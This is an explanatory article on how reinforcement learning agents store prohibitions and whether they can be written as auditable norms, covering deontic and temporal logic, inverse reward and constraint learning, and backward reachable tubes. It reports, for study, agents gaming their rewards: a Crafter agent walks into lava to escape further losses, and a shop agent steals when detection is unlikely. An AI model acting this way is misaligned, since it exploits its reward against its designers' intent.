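# Representing Learned Prohibitions in Forms Humans Can Audit and Correct

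## Why a prohibition stored in a value function is hard to inspect

Reinforcement learning uses reward to train a program, called the agent. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total over time. An action that loses points during training becomes one the agent seldom takes, so the agent can learn what to avoid as well as what to seek. An agent that has learned in this way to keep out of a room has, in one sense, learned a prohibition. But it stores no statement that the room is off limits, so a person who wants to know what the agent will avoid, or to change it, has nothing obvious to read.

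Two older fields express prohibitions in forms people can read. Deontic logic studies what follows from statements about what is obligatory, permitted or forbidden. Research on normative multi-agent systems studies groups of software agents under explicit norms, which the agents "can decide whether to follow", according to a 2005 workshop definition recorded in *Introduction to the special issue on normative multiagent systems* (Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen, 2008). Researchers have begun to test, in working systems, whether the notations of these fields can capture what a reward-trained agent has learned, closely enough for people to check and edit it.

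### How a penalty becomes a low number

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states (the situations the agent can be in), a set of actions, the probability that an action taken in one state leads to another, and a reward for each step. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. A value function is an estimate of total future reward, written V(s) for a state s and Q(s, a) for taking action a in state s. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less.

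In Q-learning, a common training method, the agent corrects its estimate after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The bracketed term is the difference between what the step turned out to be worth and what the agent had estimated. The learning rate α sets how much of that difference is added to the old estimate.

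A delivery robot in an office building earns 10 for each delivery. The shortest route crosses a private room, and the designers subtract 6 each time the robot goes through, because they want it to stay out. A longer route avoids the room but carries a penalty of 2 for time and battery use. In this example, each route is a single action that ends with the delivery, there is no discounting, and every estimate starts at 0 with a learning rate α of one half. The first trip through the room yields 10 − 6 = 4 and moves that route's estimate to 2. The next two trips move it to 3 and then 3.5, and it eventually settles at 4. The estimate for the longer route settles at 8, and from then on the robot takes that route.

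The robot could also take a muddy shortcut through the yard. This route is allowed, but cleaning the wheels afterwards subtracts 6, so its value also settles at 4. The robot's table now has the same number for a route the designers meant to forbid and one that is merely inconvenient. Nobody can tell from the table which is which, because it stores only the sum, and the 10 and the 6 can't be recovered from it.

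A table is also the easy case. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler explain in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* that an agent can store one number for each pair of state and action only when there are few states. When there are more, a neural network estimates the values. The number 4 is then calculated from all the network's weights, and no single weight is specific to the private room.

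### The prohibition as a price

Suppose builders close a corridor, which raises the penalty for taking the long way to 7 and lowers that route's value to 3. Crossing the room is still worth 4, so once the robot's estimates have caught up, it crosses the room. Nobody has changed the rule about the room, and training has worked as it should. The prohibition only lowered the value of crossing, so the robot crossed when the value of the alternative fell even lower.

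Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, gave an early example of the same effect. Their agent can buy or steal a trinket that is worth 60 to it and costs 30, and it loses 100 if it is caught stealing. Ignoring a small time penalty, buying yields 30, while stealing yields an average of 60 minus 100 times the chance of getting caught. Stealing therefore yields more than buying whenever that chance is below 30 per cent, and an ordinary reinforcement learner will learn this.

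Making the penalty very large is an obvious remedy, but it can keep the robot from ever leaving the depot. Suppose the penalty is 1,000 and the long way, back at its old cost of 2, runs past the door of the private room, where the robot drifts over the threshold one time in a hundred. The expected penalty is 10, so the long way is worth 10 − 2 − 10 = −2, and the robot does best by staying in the depot. Neufeld and colleagues describe the same problem with a self-driving car, which stays in the garage if avoiding collisions takes strict priority over everything else and the garage is the only place with no risk of one.

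So the designers have to pick a figure in between, and it is hard to say what a given figure means. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, make this complaint about fixed penalties throughout deep learning. A penalty coefficient only sets the weight of one term against the others, so its effect is difficult to predict, and finding a good one takes trial and error. In one of their examples, at least half of a neural network's parameters had to be zero, and it took seven full training runs to find a coefficient that met this requirement without overshooting. They also argue that penalties reduce accountability, because lowering a coefficient relaxes the requirement but can pass for routine tuning, whereas outsiders can check and contest a stated limit. Ramirez and colleagues do not object to penalties for soft preferences, which seems right, since a penalty is a good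 way to represent mud. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, a dissertation on norm-following agents, makes a similar distinction and objects to any scheme that turns compliance with a norm into one more score to balance against the task.

### Reading a trained network

A designer who still has the training code can read the penalty in the reward function, and for the delivery robot, a comment there could distinguish the private room from the mud. But the agent acts on what it has learned from the rewards, which can be hard to predict from the code. Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, trained an agent in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The agent earned 1 point for the first completion of each of 22 achievements and gained or lost 0.1 with changes in health. Lava carried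 no penalty, and the agent ended 69 per cent of 10,000 test episodes by walking into it. Late in an episode, few rewards remained and losing health still subtracted points, so ending the episode in lava avoided further losses. When the researchers added a penalty of 2 for dying, the agent stopped walking into lava. It also became much better at the two hardest achievements, which shows that changing a single number can have wide effects.

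Naderi and colleagues also examined the value function directly by freezing the network, changing one feature of a state, and recording how the predicted value changed. A Crafter agent can collect a diamond only if it has an iron pickaxe, so the researchers specified in advance that a state with a diamond and an iron pickaxe should receive a higher value than the same state with either or both missing. The predicted values followed that ordering in 95.6 per cent of cases. They followed the corresponding ordering for iron, which requires a stone pickaxe, in 87.7 per cent.

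This is good evidence that the network has learned the rules of the game, but the researchers already knew those rules and were testing whether the predictions fitted them. An auditor of the delivery robot could do the same. If the auditor switched the room from private to public and changed nothing else, a jump from 4 to 10 would show that privacy explains the low number. But the auditor must first think of privacy, and exceptions multiply the work, because ten yes-or-no circumstances that might affect the rule make 1,024 combinations to try.

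Low values can also mislead. When Naderi and colleagues swapped inventories between early and late states, the late-game inventory lowered the predicted value of both states in 89.1 per cent of pairs. They attribute this to full inventories occurring when few rewards are left to collect. An auditor who read low values as prohibitions would wrongly conclude that the agent must not own a pickaxe. In this training method, the value network (the critic) also only helps to train the policy, which picks the actions, so what the critic has learned is evidence of how the agent will behave but doesn't guarantee it.

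Alcaraz argues in the dissertation that penalty-trained agents are opaque, so nobody can realistically expect solid answers about which norms they favour when norms conflict, or whether they can deliberately break one.

### A vocabulary for norms

A norm is a rule that requires, forbids or permits some behaviour, and that the agent is physically able to break. A "no entry" sign on an open door expresses a norm because the agent can still walk through, which a locked door would prevent.

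An obligation is a norm that requires something. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006), someone has an obligation to return a friend's car by noon. A prohibition is a norm that forbids an act or a state, such as an airline's ban on smoking on board. Logicians write O p for "p is obligatory" and F p for "p is forbidden". They treat F p as equivalent to O not-p, so forbidding smoking is the same as obliging people not to smoke. A vertical bar adds a condition, so O(p | q) means "p is obligatory when q holds".

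In the traditional scheme, an act is permitted, written P p, when there is no obligation to refrain from it, as when a museum has no rule against sketching. But legislators and managers also grant permissions explicitly, and these can override a prohibition, as when a restaurant that bans dogs admits guide dogs. This kind of permission is called an exception, or strong permission. An auditor needs to tell the two kinds apart because the absence of a prohibition may only mean that nobody has considered the case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of websites storing people's search data before any law dealt with the practice.

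A norm conflict occurs when no available behaviour satisfies every norm in force, as when someone has promised one friend to meet Jones this afternoon and another friend not to. A contrary-to-duty obligation comes into force because another norm has been violated. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* gives the example of library borrowers, who ought to return books on time and must pay a fine if they don't. Such obligations have proved quite difficult to handle in formal deontic logics.

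An agent's norm base is the explicit list of norms, exceptions and priorities that apply to it. The delivery robot's might contain the following rules. The robot must not be in the private room unless the fire alarm is sounding. If it has entered without an alarm, it must report to the front desk before its next delivery. It must deliver urgent parcels by noon, but if the only remaining route leads through the room, the prohibition takes priority over the deadline. The value table could store these rules only as more numbers.

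### Formulas, automata and labels

For a machine to apply such a list, somebody has to write it in a formal language. Many of the systems in this field use linear temporal logic, which adds to ordinary "and", "or" and "not" a few operators for sequences of states. "Next p" is true if p holds in the following state, "p until q" if p holds at every step up to one at which q holds, "eventually p" if p holds at some point, and "always p" if p holds throughout. The robot's first norm, together with its exception, becomes

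always (in the room → alarm sounding)

where the arrow means "only if". A formula like this describes what happens and not what ought to happen. Neufeld and colleagues therefore use such formulas to write down the condition under which a norm is violated, here "eventually (in the room and no alarm)", and attach a consequence to it.

The duty to report is harder, because it depends on the past. A robot waiting at the depot with a parcel looks the same whether or not it crossed the room an hour ago. Arnold and colleagues showed that reward functions defined on the bare states cannot express some norms of this kind. A finite automaton can supply the missing memory. It is a small machine that reads the facts at each step and stores only what matters for one formula. The automaton for the duty to report has three conditions, "nothing owed", "report owed" and "violated", and starts in the first.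 If the robot enters the room without an alarm, the automaton moves to "report owed". From there, a visit to the front desk returns it to "nothing owed", and a delivery moves it to "violated". Software can build such an automaton from any temporal-logic formula about finite sequences, and this one is small enough for a person to draw by hand.

Both the formula and the automaton depend on a labelling function, which turns a raw situation, such as a camera image, into named facts like "in the room" or "alarm sounding". Formally, it assigns to each state the set of basic statements that are true there. In one of Alcaraz's examples, one state is labelled "dog", another is labelled "dog" and "cold", and a third has no labels. Neufeld and colleagues concede that a ready-made labelling function is a strong assumption for many real problems, and suggest that object detection could supply the labels.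 The assumption deserves attention in every system that makes it, because even a flawlessly written prohibition won't keep a robot out of a room if the labels don't count having two wheels over the threshold as "in the room".

### Tests for audit and correction

Auditing a norm means finding out from its stored form what it forbids, when it applies, what exceptions it has, and whether the agent acts on it. Correcting a norm means deliberately changing it so that the agent's behaviour changes accordingly, without side effects on other norms.

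1. Can a person read the norm?
2. Can that person see its exceptions, and which norm wins in a conflict?
3. Can anyone check its fidelity, meaning how closely the written norm matches what the agent has learned or does?
4. Does an edit have a predictable effect?

The delivery robot's value table fails the first two criteria because an entry of 4 doesn't show whether a prohibition contributed to it. Fidelity can't be assessed until someone writes down a norm to compare the numbers with. Someone can correct the robot's behavior by raising the penalty for the room from 6 to 8 and retraining. Crossing is then worth 2, less than the 3 for the lengthened detour, so the robot stays out of the room again. It will go back to crossing if the detour's value falls below 2.

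A written norm base passes the first two questions almost by definition, provided it is short and its labels mean what they appear to mean. The other two are harder. A list of rules can sit beside a neural network whose behavior doesn't depend on it, and an auditor who reads only the list will be falsely reassured. An auditor could test the fourth question by deleting the fire-alarm exception and running the robot again. The robot should now stay out of the room during alarms and otherwise behave as before.

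## What is lost when a prohibition is inferred as a reward or a constraint

The delivery robot's designers knew that the private room was off limits, and they chose a penalty to keep the robot out. But people follow many prohibitions without ever stating them. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a friend who makes toast in someone's kitchen without breaking the plates. The owner of a household robot could easily forget to mention plates. Researchers therefore try to infer these prohibitions from behaviour. An algorithm observes someone who already behaves well and looks for numbers that would explain the behaviour. In inverse reinforcement learning, these numbers form a reward function, while in inverse constraint learning they mark the states or actions that the person avoids.

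### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning takes demonstrations, recorded as states and actions, and infers a reward function under which those actions are optimal or nearly optimal. Ordinary reinforcement learning can then train a new agent on that reward. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark had suggested this as a way to build systems that behave as people want. Arnold and colleagues argued in their 2017 paper that it would not be enough.

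One difficulty is that many different rewards can explain the same behaviour. Scobee and Sastry (2019) point out in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because it makes all policies equally good. Algorithms need further assumptions to choose among the candidates, so the reward a person reads partly reflects those assumptions.

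The demonstrator may also behave badly. In Arnold and colleagues' shop example, the agent steals the trinket when it is unlikely to get caught. An algorithm that observes this agent will infer a reward that favours walking out without paying, and an agent trained on that reward will steal too. Arnold and colleagues concede that any method of learning from example has this weakness, but add that an opaque learner is harder to correct afterwards, for instance by talking to it.

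A record in which every customer pays does not show why they pay. One may pay because stealing is wrong, and another because the store detective catches 40 per cent of thieves, which makes stealing worth less than buying. Their records are identical. If the algorithm infers that the detective is the reason, its agent will steal in a shop that has none. Arnold and colleagues make the general point that a learner could observe the proper action in every state and still not know the reason for it. Different actions can also fulfil the same norm. For example, one person may call a nurse for someone in pain, while another rushes over to hold their hand.

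### Two norms that no reward can express

Arnold and colleagues also give an example in which the demonstrations are perfect and the method still fails. They state it in abstract symbols, but it is easier to follow as a hospital robot that moves between a depot, a lobby and a ward. From the depot or the ward, the robot can only go to the lobby. From the lobby it can go to either. It has two norms:

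- After the depot, it must pass through the lobby and go on to the ward.
- After the ward, it must pass through the lobby and must not go straight back to the ward.

A robot that obeys both goes from the depot to the lobby, to the ward, back to the lobby, and back to the depot, then repeats the route. In the lobby, it therefore has to alternate between going to the ward and going to the depot.

A standard reward function assigns a number to each combination of state, action and next state, so a trip from the lobby to the ward and back earns a fixed total, x, and a trip to the depot and back earns a fixed total, y. Over two trips, the obedient robot earns x + y, a robot that always chose the ward would earn 2x, and one that always chose the depot would earn 2y. If x and y differ, one of the robots that never alternate earns more than the obedient one. If they are equal, all three earn the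 same, and the reward gives no reason to alternate. Discounting doesn't change the conclusion. Arnold and colleagues rely on a general theorem that for any reward of this form, some policy with one fixed action per state does at least as well as every other policy.

They put the failure rate of such a fixed policy at 50 per cent. That is correct as a share of the obedient robot's visits to the lobby, since the fixed action would be wrong on every other visit. A robot that actually followed a fixed policy would do worse. Always choosing the ward would break the ward norm on every trip but the first, and always choosing the depot would break the depot norm every time. Tossing a coin in the lobby lowers the rate to 50 per cent, and no other rule without memory does better.

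A reward can make the obedient route the best one if the robot's state also records where it came from. "In the lobby" becomes two states, "in the lobby, coming from the depot" and "in the lobby, coming from the ward", with a reward of 1 for the right exit from each. A small automaton can supply this memory. Arnold and colleagues anticipate this solution but argue that a norm could depend on anything in the past, so an agent prepared for every conceivable norm would have to carry its whole history in its state. It would then never be in the same state twice, and could not generalise from one state to another. The agent therefore needs a way to select the part of its history that matters. It could merge histories that are morally alike or add only the morally relevant facts to the state, but inverse reinforcement learning contains no procedure for doing either.

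This rejoinder succeeds against the standard method, which takes the states as given. It leaves open whether a program could learn what to remember. Arnold and colleagues suggest inferring automata from examples of obedient and disobedient behaviour, and more recent systems such as *ILCL* (2025) learn temporal-logic formulas from demonstrations. The added memory is also the part of the repaired robot that an auditor can read most easily. A label that means "coming from the ward" already expresses part of a norm, and the reward function could not have supplied that label.

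Inverse reinforcement learning produces a reward function, which a designer can alter before retraining the agent. If the reward is a weighted sum of a few named features, the designer can read it as well. Arnold and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the problem when they also complain that the method leaves no values, utilities or rules "that can be accessed and changed if the need arises". But the reward function represents prohibitions only as penalties, which have the same weaknesses as the delivery robot's.

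Their alternative is to store norms as logical formulas and let the agent maximise reward only among the actions that best satisfy them. In their example, a grid of nine squares has two goals, and a one-line formula forbids the upper-left one. The agent learns to go to the upper-right goal, although the forbidden goal is easier to reach. The norm is easy to find and delete, but a person had to write it, and learning from behaviour was supposed to save that work.

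### Inferring a limit instead of a price

If penalties are the problem, an algorithm could look for hard limits instead. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) argues that in safety-critical settings an explicit set of unsafe states is more useful than a penalty that softens the same limit. Scobee and Sastry assume the reward is known and look for the limits that, when added to it, would make the demonstrations most likely. In their model, an agent usually takes good routes but sometimes poor ones, and the probability of a route is proportional to e raised to the power of its reward.

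To apply their method to the delivery robot, suppose the known reward is 10 for a delivery, minus 2 for taking the detour or 6 for crossing the muddy yard, with no penalty for entering the private room. The routes through the room, round the detour and across the yard are then worth 10, 8 and 4, and the model predicts that the robot will take them 88, 12 and 0.2 per cent of the time. Suppose also that five demonstrations all take the detour. With nothing forbidden, the probability of this is about 1 in 42,000. Forbidding the room raises it to 91 per cent, while forbidding the yard instead would barely change it, so the algorithm selects the room.

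The method adds limits one at a time and stops when the next one would improve the fit by less than a threshold. At the threshold Scobee and Sastry used in their main examples, it would stop here, without adding a limit on the yard. Unlike the robot's value table, this method can distinguish the forbidden room from the inconvenient mud, because the designers specified the penalty for mud beforehand.

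Scobee and Sastry tested the method on a 9-by-9 grid with 100 simulated demonstrations. It found limits on states, actions and features that matched the true ones, but it missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal was in the bottom-right corner, so agents had little reason to make that move, and the ban had no visible effect on their behaviour. An auditor who finds no limit on an action therefore can't conclude that it is permitted, because the demonstrators may have had no reason to take it. In a second test, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor. The algorithm located the obstacle but also marked three free squares as off limits.

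In this literature, the word "constraint" covers more than norms. In Scobee and Sastry's example of a car, one constraint rules out speeds above 100 km/h because of a speed limit, and another rules out accelerations above 4 m/s² because the engine can't produce them. The algorithm adds both to the same list, although only the speed limit is a norm, since a driver can break it.

Their method needs a finite set of states and a known model of how actions change them. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) removed both requirements by training a neural network to classify each state and action as allowed or forbidden. In one experiment, a simulated four-legged robot, whose state consists of 113 numbers, had to stay out of the region where its x-coordinate was below −3. The researchers then applied the learned constraint to a robot with two disabled legs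 and to a simple robot called Point, and both reached expert-level performance. Two rival methods also prevented violations, but they ruled out so much else that the robots earned less reward than robots trained with no constraint. For Point, Anwar and colleagues retrained the network on the x and y coordinates alone, because the rest of the original robot's state described its own body.

Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared learned limits with learned penalties in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A change in rewards can outweigh a penalty inferred from an expert, as happened with the delivery robot when the corridor was closed, whereas a hard limit still keeps the agent out of the unsafe state.

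Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in four gridworlds. They raised the reward at the goal from 1 to between 2 and 15, and the rate of random moves from 5 to 10 per cent. Agents with transferred penalties then entered forbidden squares, while agents with transferred limits stayed out. Limits take more data to learn than penalties do. The bound on the number of samples is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor, which comes to 100 when γ is 0.9. The guarantee also covers only absolute limits, and only in places that are forbidden in both environments. If the designers tolerate some violation, changes in the environment can offset a learned cost too.

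### The policy player and the constraint player

Learned limits thus withstand changes in reward that defeat learned penalties. To say what they are limits on, one has to look at how an algorithm finds them. Kim and colleagues describe the search as a game between two players, both of them parts of the training program. The policy player looks for the policy that earns the most reward without breaking the current constraint. The constraint player compares the states this policy visits with the states the expert visits, and chooses the constraint that penalises the policy most relative to the expert. The policy player then trains again under the new constraint, and so on. If J(π, c) is the total cost of policy π under constraint c, and π_E is the expert's policy, the constraint player maximises

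J(π, c) − J(π_E, c).

The result is a constraint that forbids profitable behaviour the expert chose not to engage in.

With a single task, this method easily forbids too much. An expert who only drives from home to work leaves most of the city unvisited, and the constraint player can do well by forbidding all the unvisited parts. Kim and colleagues therefore combine demonstrations from several tasks that share one constraint. They tested this in a maze where a simulated robot could walk through walls but was penalized for it. From one task, the algorithm learned nonexistent walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks, but from all ten it approximately recovered the real walls. In a separate experiment with a speed limit of 0.75, they allowed only constraints that were linear in speed, and the algorithm recovered the limit.

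The theorems of Kim and colleagues concern behaviour. With enough training, the policy breaks the true constraint hardly more than the expert does and earns at least as much reward. Identifying the true constraint would take as many suitably different expert policies as there are state-action pairs, and the group calls that goal a "red herring" on realistic problems. Setting it aside is reasonable for someone who only wants a safe robot, but an auditor needs the true constraint to know what is forbidden.

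### The wall and the brakes

*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) argues that when everything goes well, the constraint player finds the backward reachable tube rather than the failure set. In control engineering, the failure set contains the states in which the failure has already happened, such as a car touching a wall. The backward reachable tube also contains the states from which failure is inevitable, such as a car being too close to the wall and moving too fast to stop.

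A car that brakes at a constant rate a from speed v needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. If one car brakes at 5 m/s² and another at 2.5 m/s², and both drive straight at the same wall, they have the same failure set, which is contact with the wall. Their tubes differ because each begins at the car's stopping distance from the wall. At 10 m/s, the first car's tube begins 10 metres from the wall and the second car's begins at 20. At 20 m/s, the distances are 40 and 80 metres.

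Neither driver will ever demonstrate a state inside the tube of their own car, because a driver who got there would hit the wall. Qadri and colleagues' Lemma 4.1 states that the same policies are optimal for an expert who maximises an objective while avoiding the failure set and for one who maximises the same objective while avoiding the whole tube. A policy that never reaches the failure set can't enter the tube, since failure would follow, and a policy that never enters the tube never reaches the failure set, since the tube contains it. The two experts therefore have the same policies to choose from, and a demonstration can't show which of them produced it.

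The definition of the tube also allows for disturbances such as wind, and counts a state as unsafe if the worst possible disturbance would cause failure. The proof assumes that failure is certain from inside the tube, which is exact if there is no wind or if the wind is always the worst possible. In milder wind, an expert might pass through the edge of the tube without failing.

By the same reasoning, any set that lies between the failure set and the tube would fit the demonstrations equally well. Theorem 4.2 explains why the algorithm ends up with the whole tube. It considers one round of the game with a perfect solver and no constraint at the start. The policy player receives a bonus for randomness, so it visits every state with some probability. The expert receives the same bonus, and visits every state outside the tube with some probability, but no state inside it. The constraint player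 trains a classifier to tell the two apart, and the best classifier gives each state the score

log(policy player's frequency of visits / expert's frequency of visits).

If the policy player spends 2 per cent of its time in a state and the expert spends 1 per cent, the score is log 2, or about 0.7. The score is infinite everywhere inside the tube, where the expert spends no time, and nowhere else.

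Qadri and colleagues acknowledge that full coverage by the expert is hard to guarantee in practice, and note that demonstrations of many tasks come closer to it. Full coverage requires drivers who sometimes brake at the last possible moment. Real drivers leave a margin, and if all of them stop 5 metres early, their demonstrations give a classifier no evidence that those 5 metres are safe. The learned zone can then include that margin as well as the wall and the distance needed to brake.

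The experiments used a simulated car, described by its position and heading, that had to reach various goals without hitting a round obstacle of radius 1. The car rolled forward at a speed of 0.6, and wind could push it at up to 0.6 along each axis. In the agile version, the controls could change the speed by up to 1.5 in either direction, with the same limit on the turning rate. In the sluggish version, both limits were 0.7. The agile car could therefore back away from the obstacle at 0.9, faster than the wind could push it, while the sluggish car could reverse at only 0.1.

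For each version, Qadri and colleagues collected about 200 demonstrations with different starts and goals, and ran Kim and colleagues' algorithm for five rounds. They repeated this with three random seeds. They computed the true tubes with standard software, on a grid with 200 points in each of the three dimensions. The sluggish car had the larger tube, and the learned zones resembled the computed tubes in both cases. The researchers attribute the remaining errors to parts of the state space that the demonstrations didn't cover. The results agree with the theorem, but they are modest evidence because they come from one simple system.

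The agile car may also explain why earlier work seemed to recover the true constraint. A vehicle that can stop or turn almost instantly has a tube barely larger than the obstacle. Qadri and colleagues point out that agile systems are common in this literature, so researchers could easily mistake the tube for the failure set.

### Reading and transferring a learned zone

In the zone learned from the car with good brakes, being 8 metres from the wall at 10 m/s is forbidden. The only norm is that the car must not hit the wall, and the rest of the zone results from the limits of its brakes. An auditor could naturally misread the zone as a rule about keeping one's distance. Fitting better brakes would shrink the zone even though nobody had relaxed the norm.

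The learned zone is also harder to correct, because it mixes the rule with the car's braking. Suppose the site manager decides that vehicles may touch the wall at up to 2 m/s, so that they can dock. A written norm needs only one added condition. In the learned zone, the boundary has to move at every speed above 2 m/s. It moves by 0.4 metres for the car that brakes at 5 m/s² and by 0.8 metres for the other car, so nobody can work out the new boundary without knowing how hard the car brakes.

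The effect of transferring the zone from one vehicle to another depends on which has the better brakes. If the car with good brakes is given the other car's zone, it has to stay 20 metres from the wall at 10 m/s, although 10 metres would be enough, so it is safe but needlessly slow. Qadri and colleagues derive the same result for any transfer from a less agile system to a more agile one, and add that in some cases no policy can satisfy the transferred constraint.

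In the opposite direction, the car with weak brakes inherits a zone that begins at 10 metres. This works if the car's policy is planned or trained with its own brakes, because the policy will then start braking at 20 metres to keep the car out of the zone. But if engineers only check whether the current state is in the zone, a car travelling at 10 m/s will pass the check 15 metres from the wall, then hit the wall at 5 m/s even with its brakes fully on.

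Qadri and colleagues expect excess caution here too if the original system was only moderately agile. That seems too pessimistic for systems like theirs, where the sluggish car's controls are a subset of the agile car's. The agile car could also perform any manoeuvre that keeps the sluggish car safe, so no such manoeuvre passes through the agile car's tube, and inheriting that tube rules none of them out.

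One remedy they propose is to learn a zone from each of several systems and keep only the part that all of them share. With the two cars, this leaves the 10-metre zone, which still depends on the better car's brakes. Adding a vehicle that brakes at 50 m/s² would reduce it to 1 metre. The shared zone approaches the wall only as the vehicles become more agile. Similarly, for inferring rewards, *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) builds on earlier results that rewards transfer if the demonstrations come from sufficiently different dynamics (the ways actions change the state). Its algorithm chooses which dynamics to sample next, and so needs fewer demonstrations.

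Another remedy is to restrict what the constraint can depend on. Suppose the classifier receives the distance to the wall but not the speed. If some drivers creep right up to the wall to park, only the wall itself remains forbidden. Anwar and colleagues imposed this kind of restriction by giving the network for Point only coordinates. As with the hospital robot's memory, a person has to decide which facts the norm is about before the algorithm can learn it in a form that transfers.

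*Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) trains separate networks for the dynamics and the constraint, using only safe demonstrations. It uses the dynamics network to generate behaviour that would have earned more reward than the expert's, and treats that behaviour as evidence of what the constraint forbids. In principle, the dynamics network can account for the braking distance, so the constraint doesn't have to. But a fast approach to the wall would also earn more reward, so the learned constraint may still forbid some states where the crash hasn't happened but can no longer be avoided. The constraint is also still a neural network, which a person can't read.

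For a controller, though, the tube is often more useful than the failure set, because a car warned at the edge of the tube still has just enough time to brake before it hits the wall. Computing a tube normally requires knowing the failure set and is difficult for complex systems, but inverse constraint learning can approximate the tube from safe demonstrations alone. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) uses Kim and colleagues' game to build functions that keep a controller out of states it could not recover from. A known tube can also speed up training, because the agent no longer has to discover which states lead inevitably to failure.

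Qadri and colleagues compare the tube to a value function and the failure set to a reward function. A value function already accounts for what will follow an action, which makes the next action easy to choose but ties the function to one system. The wall is the same for every vehicle at the site, and a person could write it down in a line, but the tube has to be learned or computed again for each vehicle.

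## Rules in temporal logic recovered from demonstrations

Inverse constraint learning represents a one-line rule such as "the car must not touch the wall" as a zone in the car's state space. Other programs take recorded behaviour and a list of named facts, such as "in the room", and search for a short temporal-logic formula that the behaviour satisfies. People can read the formula, but it may not be the rule that the demonstrators were following.

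### Measuring how badly behaviour breaks a formula

Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) made an early attempt to recover such rules in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*. They had co-written the critique of inverse reinforcement learning with Arnold, and they still learned from demonstrations, as that method does, but inferred a temporal logic formula instead of a reward function.

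Their program needs a measure of how far behaviour departs from a candidate formula. A yes-or-no test is too coarse. Under "always outside the private room", it would treat a delivery robot that cuts across one corner the same as a robot that parks in there all day. Kasenberg and Scheutz instead count the fewest time steps that someone would have to delete from the record for the rest to satisfy the formula. They call this number the violation cost. For a record τ and a formula φ,

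Viol(τ, φ) = min Σ γᵗ, summed over the deleted steps t,

where the minimum is over all deletions that leave a record satisfying φ, and γ is the discount factor. Without discounting, a robot that spends two steps in the room has a violation cost of 2, and one that spends 400 steps there has a cost of 400.

The program scores each formula by taking the demonstrator's cost and subtracting the cost for an agent that chooses its actions at random. The demonstrator's cost alone isn't enough, because the formula "true" has zero cost whatever anyone does. Suppose the demonstrator never enters the private room in 100 steps, while a random agent would spend an average of 10 steps there. The prohibition then scores 0 − 10 = −10, which is better than the score of 0 − 0 = 0 for "true" because lower scores are better. But a random agent would hardly ever complete a long, precise sequence of actions such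 as unlocking a medicine cabinet, so a ban on doing that scores only slightly better than "true", however much it matters.

The program also favors short formulas, with length measured by the number of symbols. It scores fit and length separately, and keeps a formula unless another one does better on one criterion and at least as well on the other. The designers make the final choice. To find candidates, the program starts with 100 formulas, swaps parts between them, makes random changes, keeps the best, and repeats this for 50 generations. Kasenberg and Scheutz ran the whole search 20 times for each way of scoring the fit, and considered only formulas that begin with "always".

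### A contradiction and a clean room

Their first test has a good state and a bad state, and the agent can try or not try. Trying leads to the good state 1 per cent of the time, and not trying always leads to the bad one. A demonstrator whose rule was "always good" tried at every step of three ten-step runs. Only one run reached the good state.

When the program scored formulas by the states that occurred, 18 of the 20 searches returned "always false", which no behaviour can satisfy, and only 2 returned "always good", the right formula. The good state was so rare that the record fitted both formulas about equally badly, and they got the same score and are equally long. When the program instead scored formulas by the demonstrator's actions, using the violation cost that an agent acting this way should expect, all 20 searches returned "always good". Some also returned longer formulas that fitted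 even better, such as "always (good now or good at the next step)", so the designers would still have had to choose.

The second test involved a vacuum-cleaning robot in a world of 77 states. Its rule was to keep vacuuming until the room was clean. The room started with five units of dirt and the robot with three units of battery charge. Each step of vacuuming removed one unit of dirt and used one unit of charge. The robot had to recharge to avoid running flat, so six of its ten recorded actions were docking, waiting or undocking. One unit of dirt remained at the end.

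None of the searches recovered the intended formula. Under both ways of scoring, all 20 returned "always clean" and "always eventually clean". The intended formula was among the candidates, but "always eventually clean" is shorter, with three symbols instead of five, and fitted the record better. Kasenberg and Scheutz argue that the simpler formulas may describe the behaviour better than the intended one, since they lead to exactly the same actions.

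The formula "always eventually clean" fairly describes this robot in this room, but a robot with a mop could satisfy it without ever vacuuming, which the intended rule would not allow. A readable rule can be obviously wrong, like "always false", or it can fit the data and still differ from the rule the designers had in mind. The second error is more dangerous for an auditor because the formula looks normal.

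The search was also slow. With scoring by actions, a run in the cleaning world took about nine hours on average, and the computation grows with the square of the number of states. Part of the difficulty is inherent in the problem. *Learning temporal formulas from examples is hard* (2023) proves that finding a small formula that fits a set of examples is NP-complete for many choices of operators, so no known method is fast in every case. Kasenberg and Scheutz concede that a reward function could have represented both of their rules, and that inverse reinforcement learning would probably have found it sooner. They had not yet tested a norm like the hospital robot's, which no reward function defined on the states alone can express.

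### Why examples rarely settle the formula

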